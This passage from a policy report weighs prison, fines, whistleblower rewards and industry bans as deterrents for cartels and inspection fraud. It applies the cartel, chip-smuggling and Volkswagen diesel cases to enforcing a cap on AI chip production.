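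The two counts differ so much because they define recidivism differently. Connor counted a company as a recidivist if it had been in at least two cartels anywhere in the world during those twenty years, even at the same time. A company also inherited the offences of any business it merged with or bought. Hoechst and Rhône-Poulenc each had a conviction from the vitamins cartels, so when they merged to form Aventis, the new company started with two. Werden and colleagues counted a company only if it was convicted in the United States, then took part in a new cartel, and was then prosecuted in the United States for that one.

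Bayer's case shows how much the order of offences and punishments matters. Its affiliates were convicted three times in 2004 and 2005, over three cartels in rubber and chemicals, all of which they had left by the end of 2002. Bayer has three offences under Connor's method but is not a repeat offender under the Justice Department's, because it had not yet been punished for any of the cartels when it joined the others. The Justice Department's definition seems fairer here, since a penalty can't deter an offence that has already happened.

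An American court sentenced an Akzo Nobel affiliate in July 2001 for fixing the price of a chemical, yet the group stayed in a separate hydrogen peroxide cartel until that December. Werden and colleagues didn't count this as a relapse, because Akzo had joined the second cartel in 1998, before the sentencing. They would exclude Samsung for the same reason, although it stayed in the display cartel after paying its DRAM fine. Their definition leaves out offenders who carry on, so it would miss the behaviour that matters most in a fab that was already hiding wafers.

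Marvão, another economist, tried several definitions on the same set of companies. As FREE Policy Briefs' *Repeat Offenders* reports, the European Commission fined 510 cartel members between 1998 and 2014. Of these:

- 89 had been fined for collusion more than once
- 10 had started a cartel after being investigated for another
- 5 were recidivists on the Justice Department's definition

The last figure undercuts the claim for prison. The Commission can fine companies but can't jail anybody, and only about 1 percent of the companies it fined relapsed in the strict sense. If American companies relapsed at the same rate, the chance of finding no relapse at all among 100 convicted companies would be

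0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 percent

and among 200 it would be about 13 percent. So the clean American record is roughly what one might have seen with fines alone. The comparison is crude, because some European countries can imprison people under their own laws and the two sets of companies faced different investigators. Still, anyone who wants to credit prison has to explain why Europe's figure is so low as well.

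The Justice Department's count also misses relapses that go undetected. Connor cites studies suggesting that authorities discover only 10 to 30 percent of cartels. If the rate is 20 percent and ten convicted companies had secretly joined new cartels, the chance that none was caught would be 11 percent. For fifty companies, it would be about 1 in 70,000. The record is therefore consistent with a handful of undetected relapses, but not with dozens. In 2011, critics could also object that recent relapses hadn't had time to come to light. That objection has weakened, since PYMNTS's *Recidivism, Multiple Offending, and Serial Offending in Antitrust* (2026) still describes the United States as apparently free of relapses since 1999.

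Connor's study is a weak test of whether companies learn from punishment. He listed the 52 companies involved in the most cartels across the 1990s and 2000s, and noted that none of those punished in the 1990s had stayed out of cartels in the 2000s. But a company that reformed after 1999 was much less likely to make the list in the first place.

He does describe one clear relapse. The European Commission fined a group of companies for fixing the price of insulated heating pipes in the 1990s. In 2000, while the appeal was pending, the head of one of the German companies contacted his competitors again, and between 2001 and 2004 they rigged several bids together. A Munich court sentenced him to 34 months in prison and fined him €100,000. The fine on his company had not deterred him. One case can't settle the general question, but he is a fair example of the manager Coffee describes, who treats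 a penalty on the company as somebody else's problem.

Werden and colleagues' best argument for prison concerns general deterrence. They report that, on many occasions, members of international cartels told investigators they had fixed prices around the world but left out the United States because they feared jail. If that is accurate, the same people in the same industry behaved differently where prison was likely. But the United States also differs in other ways, such as allowing victims to sue for three times their losses. The witnesses were also talking to prosecutors who had power over their fate and were known to believe in prison. The display executives, however, included the United States in their price-fixing.

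An earlier paper by Connor, *Global Antitrust Prosecutions of Modern International Cartels* (2004), found that 167 cartels had paid more than $10 billion in fines and private settlements, or about $60 million each, which he doubted was enough. If fines have always been too small, their failure to deter is weak evidence of what a large fine would do.

### What managers say they fear

Another approach is to ask people in business what keeps them from breaking the law. Britain's Office of Fair Trading (OFT), then the country's competition authority, commissioned two surveys. The consultancy Deloitte ran the first in 2007, questioning 202 British companies and 234 competition lawyers, according to The Lawyer's *OFT chief claims newly found credibility*. The companies ranked criminal penalties for individuals above fines as deterrents, although nobody had yet gone to prison under Britain's cartel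 offence, which had been in force for four years.

The second survey, reported in London Economics' *The impact of competition interventions on compliance and deterrence* (2011), was larger, with more than 500 big companies and 300 small or medium-sized ones. Businesses named damage to their reputation and criminal sanctions as the main reasons to comply, with financial penalties close behind. In separate interviews for the UK government, businesses mostly named reputation and fines, and only some brought up prosecution or other personal sanctions. People may rate prison highly when a questionnaire mentions it but think about it less at other times.

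The surveys also gave very different estimates of how many offences each case prevents. Deloitte estimated at least five per investigation, while London Economics estimated 28 per cartel case. The UK government later cautioned that the figures were imprecise and based on what people said rather than what they did. Managers planning a cartel are also unlikely to disclose it in a survey.

The most useful result for fabs is probably the small gap between prison and fines in 2011. If a heavy fine worries a company almost as much as prison worries its managers, then adding prison to such a fine may increase deterrence only modestly. The surveys can't show by how much, because respondents weren't asked to choose between, say, a $5 billion fine and a year in jail.

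### Cartels in the laboratory

Experiments avoid the problem of hidden offences because the experimenter sees every cartel that forms. Participants usually play competing firms that can agree on prices, and they lose money if a random inspection catches them.

In the experiment in *Trust, Leniency, and Deterrence* (2015), Bigoni and colleagues varied the fine, the chance of detection, and whether a player who reported the cartel got immunity. Without immunity, players responded mostly to the chance of detection and the expected fine. With immunity, the size of the fine mattered most, and a high fine deterred cartels even when there was no chance of an inspection, because the players had stopped trusting each other. Connor mentions another of their experiments, in which leniency also reduced the number of repeat cartels.

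These experiments tested only fines, since no university would let researchers imprison participants. A study with real business people had the same limitation. London Economics (2012) recruited 93 owners, managing directors and compliance staff, all volunteers from a larger survey, and had each make three choices online about joining a cartel. The exercise took about six minutes, and it is a poor guide to how they would feel about five years in prison.

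The finding about trust does carry over to prison in principle, and it is possible to work out how. Suppose an engineer has helped to hide wafers and faces five years in prison, which is as bad as losing $10 million. The chance of conviction is 50 percent if the scheme comes to light. Reporting it would bring immunity but cost the engineer $1.5 million in lost earnings. If *P* is the chance that the scheme comes to light anyway, staying silent has an expected cost of

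*P* × 0.50 × $10 million = *P* × $5 million

so the engineer should report once *P* exceeds 30 percent. Inspectors alone have a 20 percent chance of finding the wafers. The engineer will therefore keep quiet unless there seems to be at least a one-in-eight chance that a colleague will talk, which would bring the total to 30 percent.

If the sentence doubles from five years to ten, and ten years is twice as bad as five, the threshold falls to 15 percent and the engineer should report at once, even if they suspect nobody. Without the immunity, the longer sentence would only strengthen the engineer's reason to keep quiet.

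The effects of prison and leniency are hard to separate. According to Werden and colleagues, leniency applicants helped with prosecutions that covered more than 90 percent of the commerce affected by cartels the Justice Department had prosecuted since 1999. A company's immunity also protects its cooperating employees, so the prospect of prison is part of what makes immunity valuable.

Since July 2025, the United States has given insiders a reason to report that doesn't depend on prison. Someone who provides original information leading to criminal fines or other recoveries of at least $1 million can normally get 15 to 30 percent of the money. The first payment, of $1 million, went to a person who exposed rigged online auctions of used cars. Glad warned companies that they are now competing with their own employees to report first.

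For the fab, 15 percent of a $5 billion fine would be $750 million. Any engineer who could claim that sum would report whether or not prison was a possible penalty, and the company could hardly outbid the government fifty times over. Such a reward turns a company fine into a personal incentive, which is hard to do through wages in the economists' models. The American reward scheme covers only crimes that affect the postal service, so a cap would need its own. It would also need a rule about people who helped set up undeclared production, or some might start it in order to report it.

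### Longer sentences or surer ones?

Most research on deterrence concerns burglary, drugs and violence. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed this research in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people much more reliably than the severity of the punishment. He found little evidence that making long sentences longer prevents enough crime to be worth the cost. In one study he discussed, young offenders in Florida barely changed their rate of offending when they turned eighteen and became liable to much harsher adult sentences.

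Another study in Nagin's review compares prison with fines somewhat more directly. Researchers in New Jersey randomly assigned people who hadn't paid their court fines to different kinds of follow-up. Those who faced a believable threat of jail in the near future were much more likely to pay, even though the stay would have been short. The sums and the people were very different from those at a chip company, but the experiment changed the threat and held the rest constant, which almost no study of corporate crime has done.

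Other research broadly supports Nagin's view, at least on the point that penalties have some deterrent effect. *What Deters Crime?* cites a synthesis of 700 studies that, taken together, weighed against the idea that legal sanctions have no such effect.

If the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity, Becker's idea of saving money with few inspectors and enormous penalties would work badly. A country with a limited budget for enforcing a production cap should then hire another team of inspectors before it adds five years to the sentence. Executives might differ from burglars because they have more to lose and more time to consider the risk, and a first year in prison probably frightens them more. That would be a reason to expect short sentences to deter them, but it gives little support to long ones.

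Direct evidence on companies is thin. Connor summarises two older studies that compared criminal penalties with milder ones. In one of them, Simpson and Koper followed 38 corporations charged with serious antitrust violations between 1928 and 1981. They found weak signs that a guilty verdict made a company less likely to offend again, and stronger effects when the offence was a felony than when it was a misdemeanour. But the act of Congress that made cartels a felony in 1974 also raised the maximum company fine from $50,000 to $1 million, so prison terms and fines again rose together.

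Miller's study of environmental law comes closer to separating the effects of prison terms and fines. It used cases brought by the US Environmental Protection Agency against companies and their employees from 1970 to 1997. Civil lawsuits carried much higher fines than administrative actions but were no better at preventing repeat offences. Criminal lawsuits reduced repeat offending significantly. Miller suggested this might be because owners are limited in what they can promise employees who face criminal charges, which fits the earlier point that a company can pay an engineer's fine but can't serve the prison term.

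This is probably the best evidence for personal criminal penalties, but prosecutors choose which cases to treat as crimes. If they picked companies that were already frightened or changing their management, those companies would have behaved better afterwards anyway. A criminal case also brings bad publicity and sometimes the loss of government contracts, so some of the effect could come from those rather than from prison.

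Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) pooled 106 studies in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, on subjects from pollution to workplace safety. New laws had a small deterrent effect on companies, and regulation, such as inspections, had a modest but consistent one on individuals. The results for punitive sanctions were too mixed to support a conclusion. That category combined arrests, fines and the likelihood of prosecution, so even a clear result would not have shown whether prison deters better than fines. Older studies were more likely to find an effect, possibly because their designs were weaker.

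Much the same team then statistically analysed the studies that reported enough data. In *What Works?*, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) extracted 80 effect sizes, which are standardised measures of how much a policy changed offending, from 58 studies. They sorted the policies into laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy and combinations of these. Among policies used alone, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, and not in every type of study. Combinations consistently reduced offending by both companies and individuals. The reviewers recommended regular inspections with some education and cooperation, backed by a mixture of other measures.

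This doesn't show that punishment fails to work on companies. The 80 results cover four kinds of policy and both companies and individuals, which leaves about ten for each pairing of policy and target, and fewer still that involve prison. With so little data, a real effect could easily fail to reach statistical significance. Combined policies may also have looked good partly because governments use them on the problems they take most seriously.

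Four years later, Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson (2020) planned an update of the review in *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence* and wrote that relatively little was known about whether criminal prosecution deters companies better than civil lawsuits or regulation. For a production cap, the most defensible reading is that inspections should come first, backed by penalties of some kind. The studies do not reliably show how much of the penalty should fall on individuals rather than companies.

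### Offences that nobody detects

Apart from the experiments, all of this research relies on offences that somebody discovered or admitted. If authorities find between 10 and 30 percent of cartels, Connor's 648 discovered cartels imply a total of between 2,160 and 6,480. A policy could prevent or cause a thousand cartels without clearly changing the official figures.

Counting detected cases can overstate or understate how well prison terms deter. Suppose there are 200 secret cartels and the authorities find 20 percent of them, which makes 40 cases. A new law then threatens executives with prison. 50 cartels disband, and the other 150 hide more carefully, so the authorities find only 16 percent of them, or 24 cases. Judging by cases, cartels would appear to have fallen by 40 percent, when the real fall was 25 percent. If the government had also hired more investigators and the detection rate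 had risen to 30 percent, there would have been 45 cases, and the law would have appeared to backfire.

The threat of prison would probably lead to some extra hiding. The display executives reacted to the DRAM cases by meeting in smaller groups and warning each other about written messages. Fab managers who feared prison would presumably take similar care, and inspectors might find less for a while even if most fabs had stopped cheating. Offences that can't be hidden are better tests of deterrence, which is one reason to study South Korea's law on workplace deaths.

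The timing of enforcement changes also makes the effect of prison hard to isolate. In the United States, the Justice Department overhauled its leniency policy in 1993 and won its first $100 million cartel fine in 1996. European authorities began to take cartels seriously in about 1998, and foreigners started going to American prisons for cartel offences in 1999. Any later drop in cartels could have come from any or all of these changes. To separate out the effect of prison, a researcher would need something like two similar groups of companies, facing the same fines and investigators, with only one group's managers at risk of jail. Miller's comparison of civil and criminal cases roughly approximates this, as do the cartels that supposedly stopped at the American border. The New Jersey experiment was a proper test, but its subjects were people with unpaid court fines.

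### Smuggled AI chips

The closest existing offence to undeclared production is probably smuggling the finished chips. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and wilfully breaking its export-control law carries up to twenty years in prison, twice the maximum for a cartel offence.

Prosecutors brought a series of cases starting in 2025. In August they charged two people in California with sending Nvidia chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia. In October a Texas company called Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The smuggling charge carries a maximum of ten years in prison. In November prosecutors charged four people in Florida who allegedly used a company that had "Realtor" in its name but never dealt in property. The biggest case came in March 2026, when prosecutors in New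 York charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other people with diverting servers to China. Prosecutors accused them of setting up thousands of dummy servers to fool inspectors.

A twenty-year maximum sentence didn't stop everyone. It had been law since 2018, before the export restrictions on AI chips existed, and all of these defendants would have been exposed to it. That is discouraging for anyone who expects a long maximum sentence to prevent undeclared production. The alleged dummy servers are also a bad sign, because a fab could try much the same trick on an inspector counting scrapped chips.

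These cases don't establish that prosecuting people fails to deter. Most of the conduct took place before the first case became public, when a smuggler could reasonably have thought that nobody was looking. On Nagin's view, a severe penalty should be expected to fail when the chance of being caught is low. If the prosecutions deter, people should start fewer schemes after them, and the charges brought so far can't show whether that has happened.

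Estimates of total smuggling are also too imprecise to answer the question. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with 140,000 as their middle figure. If prosecutions had cut smuggling in half, to 70,000 chips, the new figure would still be well within that range.

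The cases also don't compare prison with fines. Several of the defendants ran small trading companies with few assets, which could close down when fined. Coffee's deterrence trap clearly applies to them, and prison may be the only penalty that would deter them. A chipmaker with a factory worth billions of dollars can't close down so easily and has far more to lose, so a fine can be a much stronger deterrent. An employee who steals finished chips from a fab and sells them privately would be more like the smugglers, and the case for prison is much stronger for that person than for an engineer acting on the company's orders.

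## What does the Volkswagen case show about prosecuting engineers who deceive regulators?

The Volkswagen diesel fraud is a closer precedent for a test engineer who changes yield records than the chip-smuggling cases are. Most of the accused smugglers were traders, whereas Volkswagen's technical staff deceived inspectors for years on their employer's behalf. American courts sent two of them to prison about two years after the fraud came to light, while German courts are still trying others after more than eleven years.

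### The software and the people who built it

In about 2006, engineers in Volkswagen's diesel department in Wolfsburg began designing a new engine for the United States and realised that it couldn't meet the emission limits there. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Engineer Sentenced for His Role in Conspiracy*, they wrote software to cheat the test instead. Regulators test cars on rollers at a fixed pattern of speeds. When the software detected that pattern, it kept the emission controls fully on. Otherwise it cut them back, and on the road some cars emitted nitrogen oxides at 30 times the American limit. Inside the company, the software was called the acoustic function, after an earlier Audi program for quietening engines. Logging a batch of AI wafers as an engineering trial would disguise it in much the same way.

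James Liang, one of the engineers, calibrated the software to recognise each American test. His superiors knew what it was for. According to the statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty, engineers objected to the software, and a supervisor told them to go ahead and not get caught.

The deception lasted more than eight years. Volkswagen staff met American regulators to get each model year certified, while the engineers kept refining the software. A study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, then found that emissions on the road were more than 30 times higher than in laboratory tests. Volkswagen's staff gave regulators false explanations for over a year. On 19 August 2015, an employee disobeyed instructions from headquarters in Wolfsburg and told California's regulators that the cars ran differently during tests. The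 scandal became public the next month.

### Two prison sentences in Detroit

Liang pleaded guilty to conspiracy and helped investigators. The German broadcaster DW reported that prosecutors asked for no more than three years in prison and a $20,000 fine. In August 2017 Judge Sean Cox sentenced him to 40 months in prison and fined him $200,000. Cox hoped the sentence would deter other engineers and executives in the car industry, according to Amwal Al Ghad's *Volkswagen engineer sentenced to 40-month prison term in diesel case*.

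Oliver Schmidt had run Volkswagen's environmental office in the United States. By his own admission, he learned of the software only in the summer of 2015, long after Liang had built it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Senior Manager Sentenced to 84 Months in Prison*, he then met regulators twice in August "on the instructions of management" and hid the real reason for the high emissions. A prosecutor told the court, "Every time he chose to lie" (Fortune, 2017). Cox gave him seven years in prison, the most his plea allowed, and a $400,000 penalty.

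Schmidt joined the cover-up in its last weeks but received twice the sentence of Liang, who had made the software work for a decade. Liang's cooperation explains part of the gap, and Schmidt was more senior and had also obstructed justice. Both terms were far longer than the seven months or so that the memory-chip executives served. Two sentences from one judge are a small sample, but they suggest that an American court might treat lying to inspectors more harshly than fixing prices.

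Schmidt was in custody only because he had taken a holiday in Florida. By December 2017, American prosecutors had charged eight current and former Volkswagen executives, and five were still at large. Two of those charged, Jens Hadler and Heinz-Jakob Neusser, had held senior posts in engine or car development. Both stayed in Germany, which doesn't normally extradite its citizens to countries outside the European Union.

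Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies and has paid more than $20 billion in penalties and compensation in the United States, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *VW-Dieselskandal*. German authorities also fined the company. IAV, an outside engineering firm, paid a $35 million criminal fine for its part, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *IAV GmbH Sentenced to Pay $35 Million Criminal Fine*. A memory company that shipped undeclared stacks to a fab might be in IAV's position.

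Volkswagen's managers had expected to pay much less than $20 billion. When shareholders sued, the company argued in 2016 that the largest comparable American fine had been $100 million, or about $91 a car. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether a penalty that large deters, since nobody at the company expected one, and they probably didn't expect prison either.

### The managers who stayed in Germany

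The table gives the outcome for the main defendants as of early December 2026.

| Defendant | Post | Part in the fraud | Sentence | Served or suspended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Liang | Diesel engineer | Calibrated the software | 40 months, $200,000 | Prison |
| Oliver Schmidt | Head of US environmental office | Lied to regulators in 2015 | 84 months, $400,000 | Prison, then parole in 2021 |
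| Rupert Stadler | Chief executive of Audi | Let sales continue | 21 months, €1.1 million | Suspended |
| Wolfgang Hatz | Former head of engine development at Audi | Oversaw engines that used the software | 24 months, €400,000 | Suspended |
| P. | Audi engineer | Worked on the engines | 21 months, €50,000 | Suspended |
| Jens Hadler | Head of diesel-engine development, 2007–2011 | Fraud over more than 2 million cars | 54 months | Prison, under appeal |
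| Hanno Jelden | Head of drive electronics | Fraud over nearly 3 million cars | 31 months | Prison, under appeal |
| Unnamed manager | Department head | Fraud | 22 months | Suspended, under appeal |
| Heinz-Jakob Neusser | Head of development, Volkswagen brand | Fraud | 15 months | Suspended, under appeal |
| Martin Winterkorn | Chief executive of Volkswagen | Denies all charges | None | Trial halted |

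Police arrested Audi's CEO, Rupert Stadler, in June 2018 (Bach, 2018, *Why Audi CEO Rupert Stadler Was Just Arrested*). His trial in Munich began in 2020, and he denied the charges until May 2023, when he confessed in return for a suspended sentence. Hatz also confessed. Prosecutors still wanted him in prison, according to the Belgian broadcaster BRF, but the court suspended his sentence. These were the first German criminal verdicts in the affair.

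The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, dismissed the appeals nearly two and a half years later, according to Particle.news' *Germany’s Top Court Upholds Conviction of Ex-Audi Chief Stadler in Diesel Scandal*. None of the three will go to prison unless he breaks the terms of his suspended sentence, but all had spent months in custody before trial, about four in Stadler's case and nine in Hatz's. That custody may have been the worst part of the punishment for a wealthy executive with no criminal record.

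The Braunschweig regional court convicted four former Volkswagen managers on 26 May 2025, after almost four years of hearings. It put the damage to drivers at €2.1 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025). Hadler was sentenced to four and a half years, more than prosecutors had requested for any of the four. Neusser, who outranked Hadler by the time the scandal broke, received the lightest sentence, according to AFP's *Four Ex-VW Managers Found Guilty Over 'Dieselgate'* (2025). The convictions aren't final, so the defendants are still presumed innocent under German law.

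Judges split the case of Martin Winterkorn, the former chief executive, from the others because of his health. His trial opened in September 2024, when he was 77, and stopped within days, after he had an accident. The court has since suspended the proceedings because he is unfit for trial, and it is unclear whether they will resume. American charges against him, filed in 2018, are also unresolved.

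Two more Braunschweig trials began in November 2025 and April 2026, and another two in November 2026. One of the last two originally had eleven defendants, but prosecutors dropped the cases against eight in exchange for payments. A former head of Volkswagen's American subsidiary reportedly paid €48,500 and so avoided a public trial. The final trial opened on 24 November against six people, with more than 150 hearing dates scheduled up to December 2028, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen*.

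### Proving who ordered it and who hid it

Concealment was the easier part of the case to prove. Schmidt had misled regulators in person, so they were the prosecution's best witnesses against him. Liang's work was built into every car. Neither could plausibly say he hadn't known what he was doing, and both pleaded guilty.

Orders were harder to trace, because the evidence was inside the company. In August 2015 an in-house lawyer hinted that staff would soon have to preserve their files, and about forty employees of Volkswagen and Audi destroyed documents, many of which investigators later recovered. Engineers such as Liang could also tell investigators what the surviving records meant and who had attended which meeting. A fab's vice-president who gave orders only in conversation would leave less on paper, but the planners and engineers would still remember the orders.

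The American case against Winterkorn depends heavily on one such occasion. Prosecutors allege that at a meeting in Wolfsburg on 27 July 2015, staff told him how the company was deceiving American regulators, and that he approved a plan to continue the deception. Winterkorn denies criminal responsibility. No court has tested the allegation, and anyone who was there would now be testifying about a meeting held more than eleven years ago.

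Stadler's conviction didn't require proof that he had ordered the cheating. Prosecutors never accused him of devising the scheme, according to VOA's *German Court Sentences Former Audi Head in Emissions Scandal* (2023). He admitted that after the scandal broke, he let Audi keep selling cars that might contain the software. His lawyer said he hadn't known that the cars were rigged but had recognised the possibility, according to BusinessLIVE (2023). Under German law, someone who foresees a harmful result and accepts it can be treated as having intended it. The final Braunschweig trial rests on a related allegation that the accused knew about the software and failed to stop the company from making and selling the cars.

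That approach would suit a production cap. A vice-president who learned of a secret run in March and let it continue until December could be convicted for those nine months, even if nobody could show who started it. The sentence would probably be lighter, though. Stadler's judge had offered a suspended term in return for a confession, and a judge would probably be less willing to jail someone for failing to act than for giving an order.

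A Volkswagen executive and the defendants all blamed others. The executive told the US Congress in October 2015 that a couple of software engineers were responsible. Schmidt wrote to Judge Cox that he felt misused by his company and had followed a script approved by managers and an in-house lawyer. The four defendants in Braunschweig saw themselves as scapegoats, and three of them asked for acquittal.

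Many of the witnesses had their own conduct to hide. The presiding judge said that some had deliberately given false or vague answers, and that one had shamelessly lied to the court. Braunschweig prosecutors have opened 34 proceedings for false testimony. Dropping cases in return for a payment made this worse by raising the suspicion that witnesses had tailored their evidence to protect themselves. The judge made clear that his court wouldn't have dropped some of those cases.

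Immunity for fab staff who report undeclared production would carry a similar risk, because an engineer who wants immunity has a reason to say that the order came from above, whether or not it did. Governments could reduce the problem by requiring evidence that can be checked, such as a message or a copy of the original test data, and by withdrawing immunity from anyone who lies. Liang's arrangement was safer in this respect than a payment that ends the case, since he had admitted his own guilt before the judge decided how much credit to give him for his help.

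### Nineteen years from design to verdict

The engineers began work on the software in about 2006. Liang was sentenced about 11 years later, Stadler about 17 years later, and the Braunschweig verdicts came after about 19 years. If the last trial runs through all its scheduled dates, it will end about 22 years after the work began and 13 years after the scandal broke.

Some of the delay was bad luck. The pandemic held up the first Braunschweig trial, and in November 2026 another couldn't start on time because a defendant stayed away, citing his health. But German courts also had to hear evidence on who knew what across a very large company, while the two cases in Detroit ended in quick guilty pleas. Liang and Schmidt faced a judge who could jail them for years and prosecutors willing to bargain. Stadler also made a deal, but only after more than two years of trial.

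Delay makes a sentence less frightening to anyone who cares more about the present than the future. Take the software administrator who would lose $300,000 by refusing to delete records, and whose expected penalty for going along is $400,000. If the administrator discounts the future by 10 percent a year, a penalty that arrives after *t* years feels like

$400,000 ÷ 1.1ᵗ

which is about $331,000 after two years and $154,000 after ten. At the American pace the administrator still refuses, and at the German pace the administrator deletes the records. Doubling the sentence wouldn't fully make up for the slower court, since $308,000 is barely more than the cost of refusing.

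Recovering money has also been slow. Volkswagen settled its own claims against Stadler in 2021 for €4.1 million, or 1.4 percent of the damage of about €300 million for which he was held responsible, according to Tageblatt's *Gericht kippt Volkswagens Deal mit früherem Audi-Chef* (2026). In October 2026 an appeals court in Celle declared the settlement invalid, as ntv's *Gericht kippt VW-Vergleich mit Ex-Audi-Chef Stadler* (2026) reported, so those claims are open again. Volkswagen looks rather unlike the company in Segerson and Tietenberg's model, which recovers its fine from the employee at fault.

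### From rigged tests to false scrap records

Volkswagen's emissions fraud and undeclared chip production both rely on controlling the measurements that inspectors see. Volkswagen knew exactly how regulators would test its cars, and its fraud survived every official test for years because the tests all followed the same pattern. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring something the company hadn't prepared for. Inspectors who only read a fab's yield reports could be deceived in the same way. They would do better to test some of the rejected chips themselves, on days the fab couldn't predict.

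Prosecutors could also test any affected Volkswagen years after its sale and show the software at work, because the evidence remained in the car. If a fab ships good chips and records them as scrap, nobody can later test the supposed scrap. A rule requiring fabs to keep a sealed sample of rejected wafers for a few years would partly fix this, and it would also protect honest engineers whose yields were poor.

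Volkswagen's engineers could not easily claim an innocent mistake, because software tuned to recognise a government test had no legitimate purpose. A changed pass mark for chips is much more ambiguous, so prosecutors would probably need to show that the engineer kept two sets of figures or that somebody sold the supposedly broken chips.

The German convictions also rest on a fraud law that might not cover undeclared production. The law requires that somebody lose money, and the court found that car buyers had. Someone who buys an undeclared AI chip gets a working chip, so they may not have lost anything. American prosecutors had an easier task because conspiring to deceive a federal agency is itself a crime. A country that agreed to a cap would need a similar offence, such as giving inspectors a false declaration.

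One later case casts doubt on Judge Cox's hope that the Detroit sentences would deter others. Hino, a truck maker owned by Toyota, admitted in 2025 that its engineers had altered and invented engine test data submitted to American regulators between 2010 and 2019. They started long before Liang went to prison and continued for more than a year afterward. As with the display cartel, this is better evidence of whether prison sentences make people already offending stop than of whether they keep others from starting.

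Volkswagen's insiders were about as quiet as the display cartel's. Assuming that only the forty or so people who destroyed documents knew about the software, and that they knew for nine years, a 0.19 percent chance of each person reporting it in any year would have given the scheme even odds of staying secret that long. At that rate, there would be about a 9 percent chance that at least one of the fab's fifty insiders reported a secret run within a year, close to the 7 percent that the display cartel implies. Some of the forty probably learned of the software late, which would make the true rate higher. They also had no reward to claim, and the employee who told California did so when regulators were already asking the right question.

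## Could bans from the industry work where prison does not?

German courts suspended five of the prison sentences in the diesel cases. A judge reluctant to jail a loyal employee might still bar that person from the industry, and regulators can often seek a ban without a criminal trial.

A personal ban deters people who fear losing the rest of their career earnings. It also incapacitates offenders by removing them from the posts they used to break the law. Both effects could be strong in advanced chipmaking, because TSMC, Samsung and Intel run nearly all the leading fabs outside China. Someone who has spent twenty years etching silicon has few other places to earn the same salary, unlike a salesperson, who can sell something else.

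### What a ban would cost the person banned

Take the software administrator who would lose $300,000 by refusing to delete the records of a secret run. Suppose the fab pays $250,000 a year and the best job outside the industry pays $130,000, so that a ban costs $120,000 a year. If the administrator discounts the future by 10 percent a year, a ban of *T* years costs

$120,000 × (1 − 1.1⁻ᵀ) ÷ 0.10

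which is about $737,000 for ten years. It can never exceed $1.2 million, however long the ban lasts, because distant years count for so little.

Regulators can usually impose a ban on weaker evidence than a criminal court needs. Suppose, then, that the administrator has a 90 percent chance of a ban if inspectors find the wafers, instead of the 50 percent chance of conviction in the prison examples. At a 20 percent chance of detection, the expected cost of a ten-year ban is

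0.20 × 0.90 × $737,000 ≈ $133,000

and the administrator deletes the records. Even a lifetime ban has an expected cost of only $216,000, which is less than the cost of refusing.

Executives have more to lose from a ban. For a vice-president who earns $2 million a year more than any other industry would pay, a ten-year ban costs $12.3 million. The expected cost, which accounts for the chance of being banned, is $2.2 million. It drops to about $625,000 if the vice-president plans to retire in two years. A company can also compensate people for the risk of a ban, as it can for the risk of prison.

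These sums hold only if no other fab will hire the banned person. If a fab outside the ban's reach offers the same salary, the ban costs that person almost nothing.

Banning a planner from the industry would not necessarily stop undeclared production, because hidden wafers use the fab's existing process and the company can train a replacement. Banning the vice-president who gave the orders should help more, provided the company can't keep that person on as an adviser or as a board member, as AUO did with Hsuan Bin Chen.

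### Bans that regulators already use

Britain can bar a director from managing companies for up to 15 years if their company breaks competition law. The regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, must show that the director contributed to the breach, had reasonable grounds to suspect it and did nothing, or ought to have known about it, as the law firm Bristows explains in *Bitter medicine for Cinven*. The "ought to have known" test would suit an officer who signed a fab's declaration without asking to see the test data, and losing the right to sign declarations seems a fair penalty for doing so.

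British authorities have been able to disqualify company directors for breaches of competition law since 2003 but have used this power sparingly. The first competition case to end in disqualification involved a cartel in marine hoses, and three men received bans of five to seven years as well as prison sentences. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began using the power actively in December 2016 and had disqualified 29 directors by mid-2023, according to its *Demolition company director disqualified for 7 years for bid rigging*. Bristows gave the same total in late 2025. Two directors of a concrete supplier agreed to bans of 11 and 12 years, the longest the CMA had then secured, as Freshfields reported in *The CMA is sending clear warning shots to UK directors*.

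Most of the 29 came from small companies, where the director often started the cartel, so their cases are weak evidence of how the board of a large chipmaker would react. The CMA has also said it will ask the High Court to disqualify John Beighton, a former chief executive of the drug company Advanz, over excessive prices for a thyroid medicine. Beighton is confident in his defence, according to Chemist+Druggist's *CMA seeks to disqualify ex-pharma CEO over thyroid drug prices*.

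Directors can ask a court to let them keep working despite a ban, usually on the ground that the company needs them. In 2019 a judge let two banned directors keep running certain companies in an office-fitting group, provided the group kept an independent director to supervise its compliance (CMA, 2019). Nicholas Brown, who ran a demolition company, admitted telling staff to invoice competitors for fictional services, in return for taking part in rigged bids, and accepted a seven-year ban. The High Court refused to exempt him beyond a short handover period, according to the CMA's *Disqualified demolition director loses High Court bid to stay in role*. A fab would almost certainly argue, with some justification, that nobody but the banned director could run its process.

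The US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), bans far more people. In the fiscal year to September 2025, it obtained orders barring 119 individuals from serving as officers or directors of public companies (SEC, 2026). It also brings proceedings to bar or suspend people from working in the securities markets, usually after a conviction or a court injunction. It filed 69 of these in fiscal 2025 and 113 in fiscal 2026 (SEC, 2026).

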